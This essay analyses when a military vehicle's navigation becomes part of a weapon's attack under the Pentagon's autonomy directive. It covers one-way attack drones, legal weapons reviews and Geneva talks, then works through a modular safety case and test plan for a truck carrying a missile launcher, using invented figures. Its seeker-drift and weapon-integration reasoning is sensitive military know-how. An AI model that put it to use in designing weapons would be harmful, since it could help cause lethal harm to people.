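Engineers can check whether information about targets reaches the driving system by running the route planner twice over the same terrain to the same destination, once with a target to the north and once with a target to the south. If the routes differ, the information is getting through. Identical routes in many such pairs are good evidence that it isn't, and inspecting the planner's inputs can show that no channel for it exists. The case for separate approval is strongest when no target information reaches the driving system, because an army can then describe the whole driving task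 without mentioning the weapon. The launcher still affects the truck physically, and fire control may still use the truck's heading, but the army can handle both at the interface between the two systems.

### A vehicle that chooses its position for the weapon

Suppose the officer instead marks an area where enemy vehicles may appear and tells the truck to find a place from which the launcher's camera can watch it. The planner now has to weigh the view against the danger of getting there. A simple planner might score each position as

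V − kR,

where V is the share of the area visible from the position, R is the chance of a driving accident on the way, and k is a weight that an engineer sets.

Suppose a position's score is the share of the area it overlooks minus k times the chance of an accident on the way there. Position A overlooks 90 per cent of the area, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident on a steep slope. Position B overlooks 60 per cent, with a 0.5 per cent chance. If k is 30, A scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and B scores 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so the truck goes to B. If k is 10, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.55, so the truck goes to A. The choice switches when k falls below 20. An engineer who lowers k from 30 to 10 to give the weapon a better view quadruples the risk of an accident on this trip, without changing the software that steers or brakes.

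The choice of position also affects the attack, because an operator can pick only from the targets that the camera shows, and it would show different ones from a different hilltop. The directive lists functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, such as acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets. The list doesn't include choosing a viewpoint, but it is open-ended.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by autonomy in their "critical functions", which are selecting and attacking targets. Movement alone is not a critical function, so a self-driving supply truck falls outside the definition. But the committee's 2016 working definition counts searching for and detecting targets as part of "select". If a truck drives around to search for targets, its route planner is therefore helping to select them, even if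 a person decides on each attack and the truck isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition.

An army can restore most of the boundary through design. A separate mission planner, approved with the weapon, proposes positions, and the driving system rejects any route whose risk exceeds a fixed limit, even if the position has a good view. The old driving evidence can then support the claim that the truck either drives safely or does not go, as long as the proposed positions are within the driving system's operating domain. They may lie outside it, because good firing positions tend to be on crests and slopes, where a cargo truck seldom goes.

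### A drone whose arrival is the attack

A one-way attack drone carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits its target. Its navigation system takes it to the target area, and its final guidance then steers it into the target. During this final phase, steering the vehicle also delivers the weapon.

In a normal safety case, a truck's runtime monitor can brake for any obstacle, but the drone has to hit its target and avoid everything else. A monitor that prevented all collisions would make the drone useless, so the monitor has to distinguish the target from other objects. It relies on the target recognition software to do this, so it is neither simple nor independent.

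Even the flight to the area can determine what the drone hits. The directive classes some homing munitions as semi-autonomous if operating procedures maximize the chance that the seeker, the sensor that finds the target, will detect only the targets an operator selected. Which targets the seeker detects depends on where the drone is when the seeker switches on.

Suppose the seeker sees everything within a radius R of the point below the drone, and the operator has checked that there are no civilian vehicles within a radius C of the target. If the drone is off course by a distance e, its seeker can see ground up to e + R from the target. The view stays inside the checked area only if

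e ≤ C − R.

With C at 500 metres and R at 300 metres, the navigation error must not exceed 200 metres. If the drone is 400 metres off course, it can no longer detect the target but may detect a civilian lorry 600 metres from the target. A drone that loses its GPS signal and drifts 1 metre for every 100 metres flown reaches the 200-metre limit after 20 kilometres. An error that would be harmless on a supply flight can therefore put the wrong vehicle in front of the seeker. The check also goes out of date quickly, because a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 30 seconds.

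Weapons that steer themselves into a target have existed for decades. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the American online law journal Just Security, cites Israel's Harpy drone, which has homed in on radar transmitters since the early 1990s. The article also describes two more recent examples. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved.

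The evidence about the V2U is uncertain. Just Security's description of it as autonomous relies on Ukrainian intelligence. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Yet the brief later says Russia already fields fully autonomous systems. Spiderweb is the firmer example here because it shows navigation continuing into the attack after a person has chosen the target.

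Some separation remains possible for such drones. An army could approve the navigation system up to a handover point, provided the drone arrives there within a stated error and aborts if it can't confirm its position. Beyond that point, the army would have to assess navigation, target recognition and warhead together. The handover works only if the drone can accurately estimate its position error, which an enemy may try to prevent by broadcasting false GPS signals.

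### One program that moves and shoots

The boundary is weakest when a single learned model, or a software agent that plans and carries out a series of actions, controls both movement and weapons. If the truck used such software, it would no longer have the declared interface that an assume-guarantee contract depends on. The model might turn camera images directly into steering, speed and aiming commands, with no message such as "launcher locked" for engineers to examine.

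How much of the driving evidence still applies after an update depends on how the parts of the system share their training. Many neural networks have a common part that processes images and separate output parts for different tasks. Suppose one output part steers the truck and another recognises tanks. If engineers retrain the common part on new pictures of tanks, the steering may change too, and the old driving tests no longer describe the software on the truck. If they freeze the common part and the steering part and retrain only the tank recogniser, the steering commands stay the same for the same images, so the old driving evidence still applies, provided the new recogniser doesn't slow the computer down. Engineers can't do this with a model trained as a whole to complete missions.

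Engineers can still separate the model's driving and firing outputs. A hardware switch can keep the firing circuit open until a person closes it, and an independent monitor can brake the truck. These measures limit the harm a bad command can do, but they don't make it possible to approve the model's driving separately, because its choice of route may depend on what it is planning to attack.

The documented systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly coordinate movement and weapons across many vehicles. Anduril, an American arms company, sells its Altius drones with software called Lattice. According to Just Security, drones linked by Lattice can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group under one operator. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still decides whether each attack goes ahead. Ukraine's Delta software combines drone video, satellite images and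 other reports into one picture of the battlefield and helps units keep their drones out of each other's way, according to CSIS. CSIS expects such software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to attacking it.

With that software, an order to move and an order to attack can be the same message. CSIS gives the example of an army reconnaissance drone directing a navy attack drone because the navy drone is closer to the target. The program that tracks every vehicle's position selects the one that attacks, and that selection also determines the route.

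There is much less public evidence of one learned model doing all of this. Neither CSIS nor Just Security describes the V2U's software in enough detail to tell whether it is one model or several. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and execute series of actions, but this is a supplier describing what it hopes to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within autonomous weapons. The dispute arose because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow that use and called such models too unreliable for it.

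### What a change of software sets off

In all four cases, the directive requires hardware and software checks and realistic tests, both during development and in operational conditions. Testers must consider an adaptive enemy and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that appears only when the parts work together. A supplier's record of driving tests can contribute to this evidence, but nothing in the directive allows it to replace tests of the armed vehicle.

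The rules on retesting are more favourable to reuse. After the first round of operational tests, any further change needs enough checking to show that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The department encourages automated tools, including simulation. Testers must also identify new "operating states", which describe what the system is doing at a given moment. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests if the Pentagon's test director requires them. A change to the "state transition matrix", the table of which states can follow which, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

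That table grows quickly when the truck carries a launcher. With three driving states (parked, driving and emergency stop), the table for a cargo truck has 3 × 3 = 9 entries. Adding a launcher that can be locked, raised or armed gives nine combined states and 81 entries. If a software release adds a fourth driving state, such as creeping at walking pace, the cargo truck's table grows by 7 entries, to 16, and the launcher truck's table grows by 63, to 144. Engineers can rule out many of the new entries by forbidding the truck to creep unless the launcher is locked, but they have to show that the rule works.

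For an autonomous weapon, a new driving release could require senior officials to review the weapon again. A modified version needs a new review if its "system algorithms", missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't restrict "system algorithms" to those that select targets. A new route planner that lets the vehicle search a city instead of open country could therefore need a review because it changes both the algorithms and the operating environment, whereas a correction to the braking software probably wouldn't. In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review.

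These rules depend on somebody noticing the change, because a conditional approval is worth little if nobody checks its assumptions. The directive requires monitoring that identifies when a new design or environment calls for more tests, but in practice this may be patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

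### The ordered update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which aims to speed up the military use of AI. The deadline was 3 September. No new text appears to have been made public by early December, though the department could have revised the policy without publishing it. The department has also set dates for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, but the milestones reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) don't include a new directive. The 2023 wording is therefore still the public guide to when navigation becomes part of the attack.

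The memorandum affects suppliers of driving software, though it doesn't redefine autonomous weapons. It requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without official knowledge and approval. A supplier that sends monthly updates to commercial lorries could not do the same for the army's truck without that approval.

Congress may put part of the policy into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would legally require "appropriate levels of human judgment". A text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would also require personnel to monitor deployed AI-enabled weapons consistently. These provisions concern the people responsible for a weapon and would not change where navigation ends and attack begins.

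Bondar and Mande want the updated directive to cover the software that directs munitions as well as the munitions themselves. They accept that the directive's definition is functional, since it depends on who selects and engages targets, but they object that officials apply it only to the munition and overlook the software. They expect lethal decisions to be made increasingly in orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns targets to vehicles. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, whether inside a munition or commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

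That definition suits software that controls both movement and firing, because a supplier couldn't escape review by calling its product a fleet manager. But CSIS also describes the intended scope more loosely, as any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Delivering missiles or fuel to a launcher can lead to a kill, so a route planner that does either would qualify. If the Pentagon adopted that wording, the directive would cover nearly all driving software in combat units, and the first case would lose the distinction that makes separate approval possible.

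A Just Security article argues for clarifying the existing terms, including the "specific target group" that a semi-autonomous weapon may attack. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 20 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel almost 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the search could cover a large area that no operator has examined. With an answer, engineers would also know whether the navigation system's task ends where the tanks were seen or wherever the drones find one.

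The article also stresses that a weapon's classification can depend on an army's orders. The Altius may be able to complete an attack alone but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous weapon. If a commander dropped the requirement for an operator's consent, the drone would become an autonomous weapon without any change to its software. An approval for a navigation system should therefore name the modes of use it covers as well as the software version.

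The Just Security and CSIS proposals are closer than they look. Just Security concedes that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms and says the update should explain where agentic software belongs. Its approach is the safer starting point for separate assurance because it keeps ordinary driving out of weapons policy. But it also needs the narrower CSIS definition, so that software that assigns both routes and targets counts as part of the weapon.

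### The talks in Geneva

The Pentagon's definitions don't bind other countries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group of governmental experts they created in 2016 was still working on draft text in 2025. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security reports that the core goals remain unmet, partly because governments disagree about definitions.

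The experts' mandate was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. States make decisions under the convention by consensus, so one government can block a binding text. Any new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

The choice of definition would matter to makers of navigation systems. A rule based on critical functions would not directly cover most of them, and the directive doesn't either. Some of the limits under discussion would still affect them indirectly. The Red Cross committee, for example, has recommended since 2021 that states limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate. A weapon can't keep within a geographical limit if it can't determine its own position, so a state would need evidence about navigation to show that it is complying.

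### Do weapons lawyers have to review driving software?

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges member states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the armed forces intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. If the weapon needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before development and another before fielding.

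Driving software for a cargo truck isn't ordinarily a weapon, so it wouldn't need such a review on its own. When the truck gets its launcher, the lawyers review the armed system, and they consider the driving software to the extent that it affects what the weapon hits. In the first case, that may mean only the accuracy of the heading. In the third, it includes all of the final guidance, because the law prohibits attacks that can't be directed at a specific military target.

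A software update can therefore reopen a legal question without anyone intending it. If the lawyers approved the attack drone on the basis that it reaches its search area with an error of at most 200 metres, they need to see any navigation release that allows 400 metres under GPS jamming, because that basis no longer holds. The supplier can't know this unless the army tells it which figures the legal review used. The contract between the navigation system and the weapon is the natural place to record them.

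ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 Pentagon order that simplifies legal reviews of equipment for defending against drones. Lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and equipment that isn't a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will not face extensive review. A driving camera resembles such a sensor as long as it only keeps the truck on the track, but not once it also picks out what a drone will hit.

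Legal review also has a different purpose from a safety case. It determines whether an armed force could lawfully use the weapon, so a launcher could pass even if the truck carrying it doesn't stop for pedestrians.

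## How is a divided safety case built, and what must be tested again?

The army and both suppliers need one place to record figures such as the heading accuracy that a weapon requires from a driving system, and a modular safety case can provide it. Tim Kelly and Iain Bate of the University of York developed much of the method in the early 2000s for aircraft whose functions share computers. An army could use it to work out which of the cargo truck's old tests still count once it has its launcher. The truck's figures are again invented.

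### Drawing the argument

*Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* (Bate and Kelly, 2003) uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents a safety argument as a diagram. A goal is a claim about the system. Engineers divide each goal into smaller ones until evidence can support them directly, and add a strategy to explain how they made the division. Context states the conditions under which a goal holds, such as the operating domain. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

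For the truck, one goal might be that it stops before it hits a person on the track. The context is roads and graded tracks, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour, with up to two tonnes aboard. The strategy is to argue separately about noticing the person, using detector tests as evidence, and about braking, using brake tests. Both arguments depend on a further goal, that the driving computer has enough voltage to run. That goal keeps the diamond that marks it as undeveloped, because the driving supplier doesn't control the battery.

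*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) extends the notation so that separate teams can write separate modules. Its main addition is the "away goal", a claim that one module uses and another supports. The symbol includes the supporting module's name, so the driving supplier can draw the voltage claim as an away goal that points to the module on power and networks. The reference for the symbols is now the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

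Each module also needs a published interface. It lists the goals the module supports, the goals that still need support from elsewhere, the module's evidence and context, and every reference to another module's goals, evidence or context. Kelly calls this a "grey box". A supplier can keep the steps of its argument private but must reveal all its context and evidence, however deep in the argument, because an undeclared assumption can make reuse unsafe. This may be awkward for competing firms, but the army could receive both interfaces and compare them itself.

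### Six modules for one truck

The army owns the top goal, which is that the armed truck is acceptably safe to drive and to launch missiles within its operating domain. Six modules support this goal.

The truck's maker writes the platform module. In it, the maker claims that the chassis, brakes and power supply perform as specified, and assumes that the payload stays within weight and height limits.

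In the driving module, the supplier claims that the truck keeps to its route, stops for people and obstacles, and reports its heading accurately. The supplier assumes a steady voltage, a clear space around the sensors, and a locked launcher whenever the truck moves. If the supplier wrote its case to a civilian standard, its claims may not match the army's terms. Kelly suggests a mapping module, in which engineers break the claims under each standard into parts and argue from one set to the other. They can reuse the mapping if they define it well, although Kelly admits that real mappings are more complex than his example.

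The launcher's supplier claims in the weapon module that the launcher fires only on a valid command and stays locked during travel. The supplier assumes that the truck is parked on a slope of no more than 5 degrees before a launch and that the heading is accurate enough for aiming.

The partitioning module covers the shared power supply and network. Its claim is that a fault in the launcher can't deprive the brake controller of power or block its messages. The prime contractor, the firm that assembles the vehicle, is a natural choice to own this module. Kelly calls this kind of module a "backplane" argument. Once it exists, the other teams can rely on it without repeating the argument.

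The army writes the operator module, where it claims that trained operators notice danger and respond in time, assuming accurate displays and a manageable workload. Dividing a safety case by equipment makes it easy to forget the people. British rules for naval ships, as Kelly described them in 2003, required separate safety cases for units that could operate independently, including weapon systems. He points out that such cases are rarely independent, because the units share an operating context and often the same people.

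Finally, the integration module contains the claim that the other five parts don't endanger each other. An army could instead ask each supplier to cover its own interactions. In *Safety case architectures to complement a contract-based approach to designing safe systems*, Bates, Bate and colleagues compare the two layouts for an aircraft's stores management system, which selects, releases and jettisons missiles and fuel tanks. They prefer a separate module for interactions, because otherwise each module has to contain claims about its neighbours and refer to similar claims in theirs. Five modules could then need 20 cross-references, four from each, compared with five if each module refers only to the integration module. Someone still has to examine the ten pairs of modules, but one owner is responsible for all of them. Bates and colleagues based their preference on reasoning about a small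 example and did not try both layouts on a real programme.

Part of the integration module can also be reused. Bate and Kelly separate whether a component sends the right value from whether the network delivers that value intact. Engineers can check delivery once for all payloads, but for each new combination they must recheck whether "launcher locked" is true and whether the driving system responds to it correctly.

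### A contract for the truck and launcher

When one module meets a need of another, the engineers record this in a contract. They list the modules, the goals each supports for the other, and the context and evidence they have found to be consistent. The table shows the terms that matter most for the truck.

| Subject | Agreed limit | Who must show it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Payload of up to 2 tonnes; loaded truck's centre of gravity no higher than 1.15 metres with the launcher lowered | Launcher supplier | Truck maker and driving supplier |
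| Power | Launcher draws no more than 150 amperes from the truck | Launcher supplier | Driving supplier |
| Position accuracy | Heading within 0.2 degrees and position within 5 metres, or a warning that they are not | Driving supplier | Launcher supplier |
| Movement while the weapon is live | Launcher rises or arms only when the truck is parked; truck stays parked until the launcher is lowered and locked | Both suppliers | Army |
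| Behaviour after a fault | If messages stop for half a second, fire control opens the firing circuit and the driving system stops the truck | Both suppliers | Army |

Each limit needs a reason an engineer can check. With a track width of 1.9 metres and a centre of gravity 1.15 metres high, the rigid-truck formula gives a tipping limit of 0.83 g. The tyres slide at 0.8 g, so the truck would slide before it tipped, as it did with cargo. A current of 150 amperes through the supply's resistance of 0.02 ohms lowers the voltage by 3 volts to 21 volts, just above the 20 volts at which the driving computer restarts.

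Kelly gives three rules for writing such terms so that a later payload can also meet them. Engineers should state what they will accept rather than what they would like. They should specify the result and leave the method open, so the contract could set a minimum voltage at the driving computer without requiring a second battery. And they should keep the context as wide as the evidence allows. Kelly gives the example of a mains adaptor approved for 110 to 250 volts, which works in more places than one approved for a narrow range. A wider claim means more testing for the driving supplier, because a claim for every height up to 1.15 metres needs tests at 1.15 metres, even if the first customer only carries water.

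Some contracts pass requirements down from the whole system to a part, and others connect parts at the same level. The army's demand that the truck stop for pedestrians is the first kind, and the army can enforce it through the purchase contract. The heading limit is the second kind. It connects two suppliers who may have no commercial agreement with each other, so the army has to put the same figure in both purchase contracts and change both when the figure changes.

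### Finding conflicts on paper

Bate and Kelly describe three steps for combining two modules. Engineers match the goals one module needs with the goals the other supports, check that the context and evidence of both are consistent, and confirm that every item one module refers to exists in the other.

Matching each supplier's requirements to the other's claims shows which requirements nobody has taken responsibility for. The launcher's supplier needs a slope of no more than 5 degrees before a launch, but the driving supplier claims only that the truck is parked. The slope goal therefore keeps the diamond that marks it as undeveloped, and someone has to add a level sensor or a rule for choosing firing sites. Matching also shows where the two suppliers' figures are incompatible. If the driving supplier has shown a heading accuracy of 0.5 degrees, that is ample for driving but does not meet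 the 0.2 degrees that fire control needs. If the launcher's motor draws 300 amperes when it starts, more than the truck can supply, the launcher's supplier must change the motor or provide a separate power supply.

The consistency check is harder because one module's evidence may assume independence that another module's context contradicts. For example, the driving supplier's failure analysis may treat the camera and the laser as independent, while the launcher's description includes smoke that obscures both. Nobody will notice the conflict unless one person reads and understands both documents. Bate and Kelly call comparing different kinds of safety analysis a significant challenge in its own right.

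The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns that engineers easily overlook units of measurement, the order in which computers store bytes, and reference points. If the driving system reports its heading from true north and fire control expects magnetic north, a 3-degree difference between the two puts the line of fire about 105 metres off at 2 kilometres. Assumptions can differ, though, as long as the combined case claims no more than its parts allow. If the driving system can handle slopes of up to 15 degrees and the launcher up to 5, the army can approve driving on slopes of up to 15 degrees and launching on slopes of up to 5.

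### Replacing the cargo with a launcher

The army can now go through the cargo truck's evidence item by item. In this example the launcher weighs two tonnes and meets the contract, and the driving software and sensors are unchanged.

| Evidence from the cargo truck | With the launcher | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Development and review records for the driving software | Survives | The software is the same |
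| Detection of people ahead, in daylight | Survives | The forward cameras and their view are the same |
| Stopping distance at full load | Needs an argument | The weight is equal, but a higher load presses harder on the front wheels under braking |
| Runtime monitor's proof | Needs an argument | The proof holds only if its braking figure does |
| Record of driving hours | Needs an argument | It covers only hazards that a cargo truck can meet |
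| Speed limits in bends | Produce again | The truck tips more easily |
| Detection of people behind | Produce again | The launcher blocks part of the laser's view |
| Radio and GPS reception | Produce again | The launcher adds a transmitter and a large metal body |
| Operators' response times | Produce again | Operators now have weapon tasks |
| Safe responses to faults | Produce again | Stopping may leave live missiles unguarded |

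An item that "needs an argument" usually needs a few tests as well. For the brakes, engineers could calculate how the higher load shifts weight between the axles, predict the stopping distance, and confirm the prediction with some test runs. They would have to repeat the full set of tests on different surfaces and at different temperatures only if the prediction failed.

Half of the rows have to be produced again, but that count is a poor measure of the work saved, because some rows take much longer than others. A trial of driving hours can occupy a fleet for a year, whereas a team might measure the laser's blocked area in a day. Separate assurance is therefore worth most if the army can justify still relying on the driving hours. To do that, it has to sort the hours by the hazards they tested. Hours of forward driving among pedestrians, for example, are still relevant.

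Kelly sorts changes into three classes by how far they spread through a safety case. A local change affects one module, a non-local change affects several, and an architectural change affects most of them. Redesigning the launcher would be a local change if the new design still met every term of the contract. If the supplier wanted the truck to creep forward while the launcher was raised, the change would be non-local, because the driving, platform and integration modules all depend on the truck staying parked. Moving fire control onto the driving computer would be an architectural change.

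Kelly's own example is a generic aircraft computer whose safety case has 14 modules. Modifying one application affects one module and leaves 13 unchanged. Adding an application requires a new module and changes to two others, leaving 12 unchanged, provided that the interfaces stay the same. Kelly offers these counts as illustrations, not as measurements from a real programme. Adding the first launcher to the truck disturbs a much larger share of the case, since it requires a new weapon module and affects at least four of the other five. An aircraft application mostly shares a computer with its neighbours, while a launcher also shares the truck's springs, its sensors' view and its operator.

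Later payloads could need less assessment if the army approves a class of them in advance. Kelly calls such a class a "blueprint", with its own argument that every arrangement inside it is safe. A blueprint for passive loads might allow any load that stays within set limits on weight, height and power, sends no messages, blocks no sensor and carries nothing explosive. A water tank or a pallet of rations would then need only a check against those conditions. Launchers fit this scheme less well because they are meant to exchange messages with the driving system, and Bate and Kelly hold that nobody can argue once and for all that intended interactions are safe.

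### From dummy mass to live missiles

Paper analysis covers only the interactions someone has thought of, so the army also has to test the combination. The test sequence described here is an illustration with invented limits. It adds one source of danger at a time, so that engineers can tell what caused a failure and find most faults before a missile is on the truck.

The first tests use a steel frame with the launcher's weight, shape and centre of gravity but no electronics. The truck brakes, turns, climbs and reverses with the frame aboard. To pass, it must stop within 20 metres from 40 kilometres an hour in all 59 runs. If the true success rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 per cent. On a tilting platform, the uphill wheels must stay on the surface up to a tilt of about 39 degrees, equivalent to 0.8 g. Because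 the truck leans on its springs, the wheels may lift at 35 degrees, or 0.70 g. In that case the contract's height limit, which came from a formula for a rigid truck, was too generous, and the army must lower the limit or restrict speed in bends.

Next, the real launcher goes on the truck without missiles, and a measuring instrument is connected to the firing circuit in place of the ammunition. The launcher rises, turns and aims while the driving system runs. Bates and colleagues advise examining each exchange for function, timing and value, which suggests three pass criteria for the heading message. The message must arrive whenever fire control needs it, be no more than a tenth of a second old, and agree with a surveyed direction to within 0.2 degrees. The voltage at the driving computer must not fall below 21 volts, and fire control must reject every attempt to arm the launcher while the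 wheels are turning.

Interference tests come next, with the weapon still inert. Four transmitters have 16 on-off combinations, and testers should point the launcher in several directions during each, because its metal body affects reception. The truck must respond to every stop command within half a second, and the error in its estimated position must stay within the contract's limit. The current that the firing circuit picks up must stay below the level the army's ammunition specialists allow.

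In the fourth stage, engineers deliberately cause faults. They unplug cables, freeze messages at their last value, restart computers while the truck is moving, flood the network with meaningless traffic and send a false "locked" signal. To pass, the truck must respond to each fault as agreed and in time, and no single fault may leave it moving with an armed launcher. The operators' displays must also show the fault, or show that the state is unknown.

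These tests should cover start-up and shutdown. C. H. Pygott's generic safety argument for aircraft electronics, which Kelly reprints, describes a program that starts quickly and reports a slower one as failed because it has not yet sent anything. If the driving computer is ready in 20 seconds and fire control needs a minute, the driving computer could wrongly report a launcher fault at the start of every mission. Crews would soon learn to ignore the warning. When the truck shuts down, fire control might switch off first and leave its last message, "locked", in the driving system's memory.

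The army fires missiles only after these steps, from a parked truck on a range, with everyone outside the danger area. The driving system stays on so that engineers can see how the shock affects it. After each launch, the truck must have moved less than 5 centimetres, its estimated speed must return to zero, and its cameras must point within a tenth of a degree of their original direction. The crew also uses a dummy missile to rehearse its response to one that fails to leave the rail. Missiles are expensive, so there will be few launches, and they prove little by themselves. Even if five out of five succeed, the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The launches are mainly useful for checking the engineers' predictions of shock, heat and smoke, on which the rest of the argument relies.

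The last stage is a complete mission on the range. The truck drives to a firing point, launches and leaves, while the operators do all their driving and weapon tasks. The mission passes if the logs show no breach of any contract term. A few missions may not provide enough evidence for the operator module. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators respond correctly at least 99 times in 100, the army needs 299 trials without an incorrect response, and would probably run most of them in a simulator.

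If the truck fails at any stage, engineers correct the fault and go back to the earliest stage that the correction could affect. For example, a stronger bracket for the launcher changes the truck's weight, so they repeat the brake tests.

Some properties are hard to divide between suppliers. Suppose the brakes must act and the firing circuit must open within 1 second of an operator pressing "stop". The army could allow 0.4 seconds for the radio link, 0.1 for the network, 0.2 for the driving computer and 0.3 for fire control. Each supplier can then test its own part. But the delays rarely all reach their maximum together, so this method may reject a driving computer that takes 0.25 seconds even though the complete truck always responds in 0.7. Measuring only the complete truck avoids this problem, but the measurement must be repeated whenever any part changes. The SCSC Assurance Case Working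 Group describes both approaches and notes that measuring only at system level can break the modularity of the safety case.

### Forty combinations before anything changes

The fault tests and the inert tests both have to cover a range of truck states. Suppose the truck has eight driving modes: parked, normal driving, creeping, reversing, following another vehicle, remote control, driving with a failed sensor, and emergency stop. Suppose also that the weapon has five states: off, locked with the power on, raised, armed, and unknown. That gives 8 × 5 = 40 combinations.

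Accidents often begin when something changes, so transitions matter too. From each of the 40 combinations, the truck can switch to seven other driving modes or the weapon to four other states, which makes 40 × 11 = 440 single changes. If both can change at once, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible transitions.

The contract reduces the testing by forbidding a raised or armed launcher in the seven modes in which the truck may be moving. This removes 14 combinations and leaves 26, with 230 single changes among them. At 15 minutes each, testing those changes would take about 58 hours for one surface in one kind of weather. Engineers also need to try the 56 single changes that lead from a permitted combination to a forbidden one, to confirm that the truck blocks them.

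Forbidden combinations can still occur. For example, a broken latch can let the launcher rise while the truck is moving. The army therefore still needs a planned response for each of the 14 forbidden combinations. A simulator can run through all 1,560 changes overnight, so the army can reserve the real truck for testing the most dangerous ones and a sample to check the simulator's accuracy.

### Changes that should reopen the approval

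At least the following changes should prompt the army to look at the approval again:

- The driving supplier retrains the model, even on more data of the same kind.
- Either supplier changes the meaning, timing or accuracy of a message between the two systems.
- The launcher carries a new missile that differs in weight, exhaust or electrical sensitivity.
- Someone moves or replaces a sensor, antenna, battery or mount.
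- Driving and fire control begin to share a computer or network that they didn't share before.
- The army sends the truck to new terrain or a new climate, or wants to launch on the move.
- One operator takes over the work of two, or supervises a second truck.
- Records from service show that an assumption has failed, for example that the voltage has dropped to 19 volts.

Most of these changes lead to a limited review. If the new missile is lighter than the old one but otherwise identical, recalculating the balance may be enough. The review is harder to limit when the driving model is retrained. The truck's weight, power supply and messages stay the same, but the integration module may depend on behaviour that nobody wrote into the contract, such as how sharply the truck usually brakes. If the retrained model brakes harder for shadows, the launcher's latch takes more jolts than its supplier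 expected.

The army could handle retraining in two steps. The supplier would first replay a fixed set of recorded drives through the old and new models, explain every large difference in their commands, and repeat the independent detection tests and the closed-loop tests. The army would then repeat the stages with an inert launcher and injected faults, but could skip live fire if the truck's movements stayed within the limits already tested. An update would take less work than a new approval, but still enough to limit how many the army can accept each year.

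Approval also has to apply to an exact combination of versions. If all six modules cite each other by issue number, a correction to one forces new issues of the other five, which also cite each other. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends a single index that lists the current issue of every module, so only the index and the corrected module change. The army would then sign a numbered issue of the index. It must also check that the software and parts on each truck match that issue, because a mechanic who fits an older launcher computer creates a combination nobody has approved.

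Engineers may have to do much of this checking by hand. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group found in 2021 that very few software tools fully supported modular arguments. *Standard support*, the feature list for the GSN diagram program gsn2x, marks module interfaces and contracts between modules as unsupported.

### Do separate modules hide gaps or expose them?

Critics of modular safety cases worry that dangers will be missed between modules with different owners, and Kelly himself shares that worry. He adds that a programme may put most of its effort into one module and leave another weak, which undermines every module that relies on the weak one. This could easily happen if the driving supplier has a large safety department and the launcher supplier has a small one.

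He replies that planned modules with explicit interfaces make dependences visible. The truck's missing slope limit supports this. A sentence such as "the vehicle will be on suitable ground" might have passed without question in one long document, but the modular case showed it as a goal marked with a diamond and assigned to no one. A single document would not remove the underlying problem either, because several firms would still have to build the truck and write about their own parts. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group observes that when teams contribute to a large case without a clear structure, the relations between their parts may stay implicit, and reviewers find it hard to spot omissions or duplicated work.

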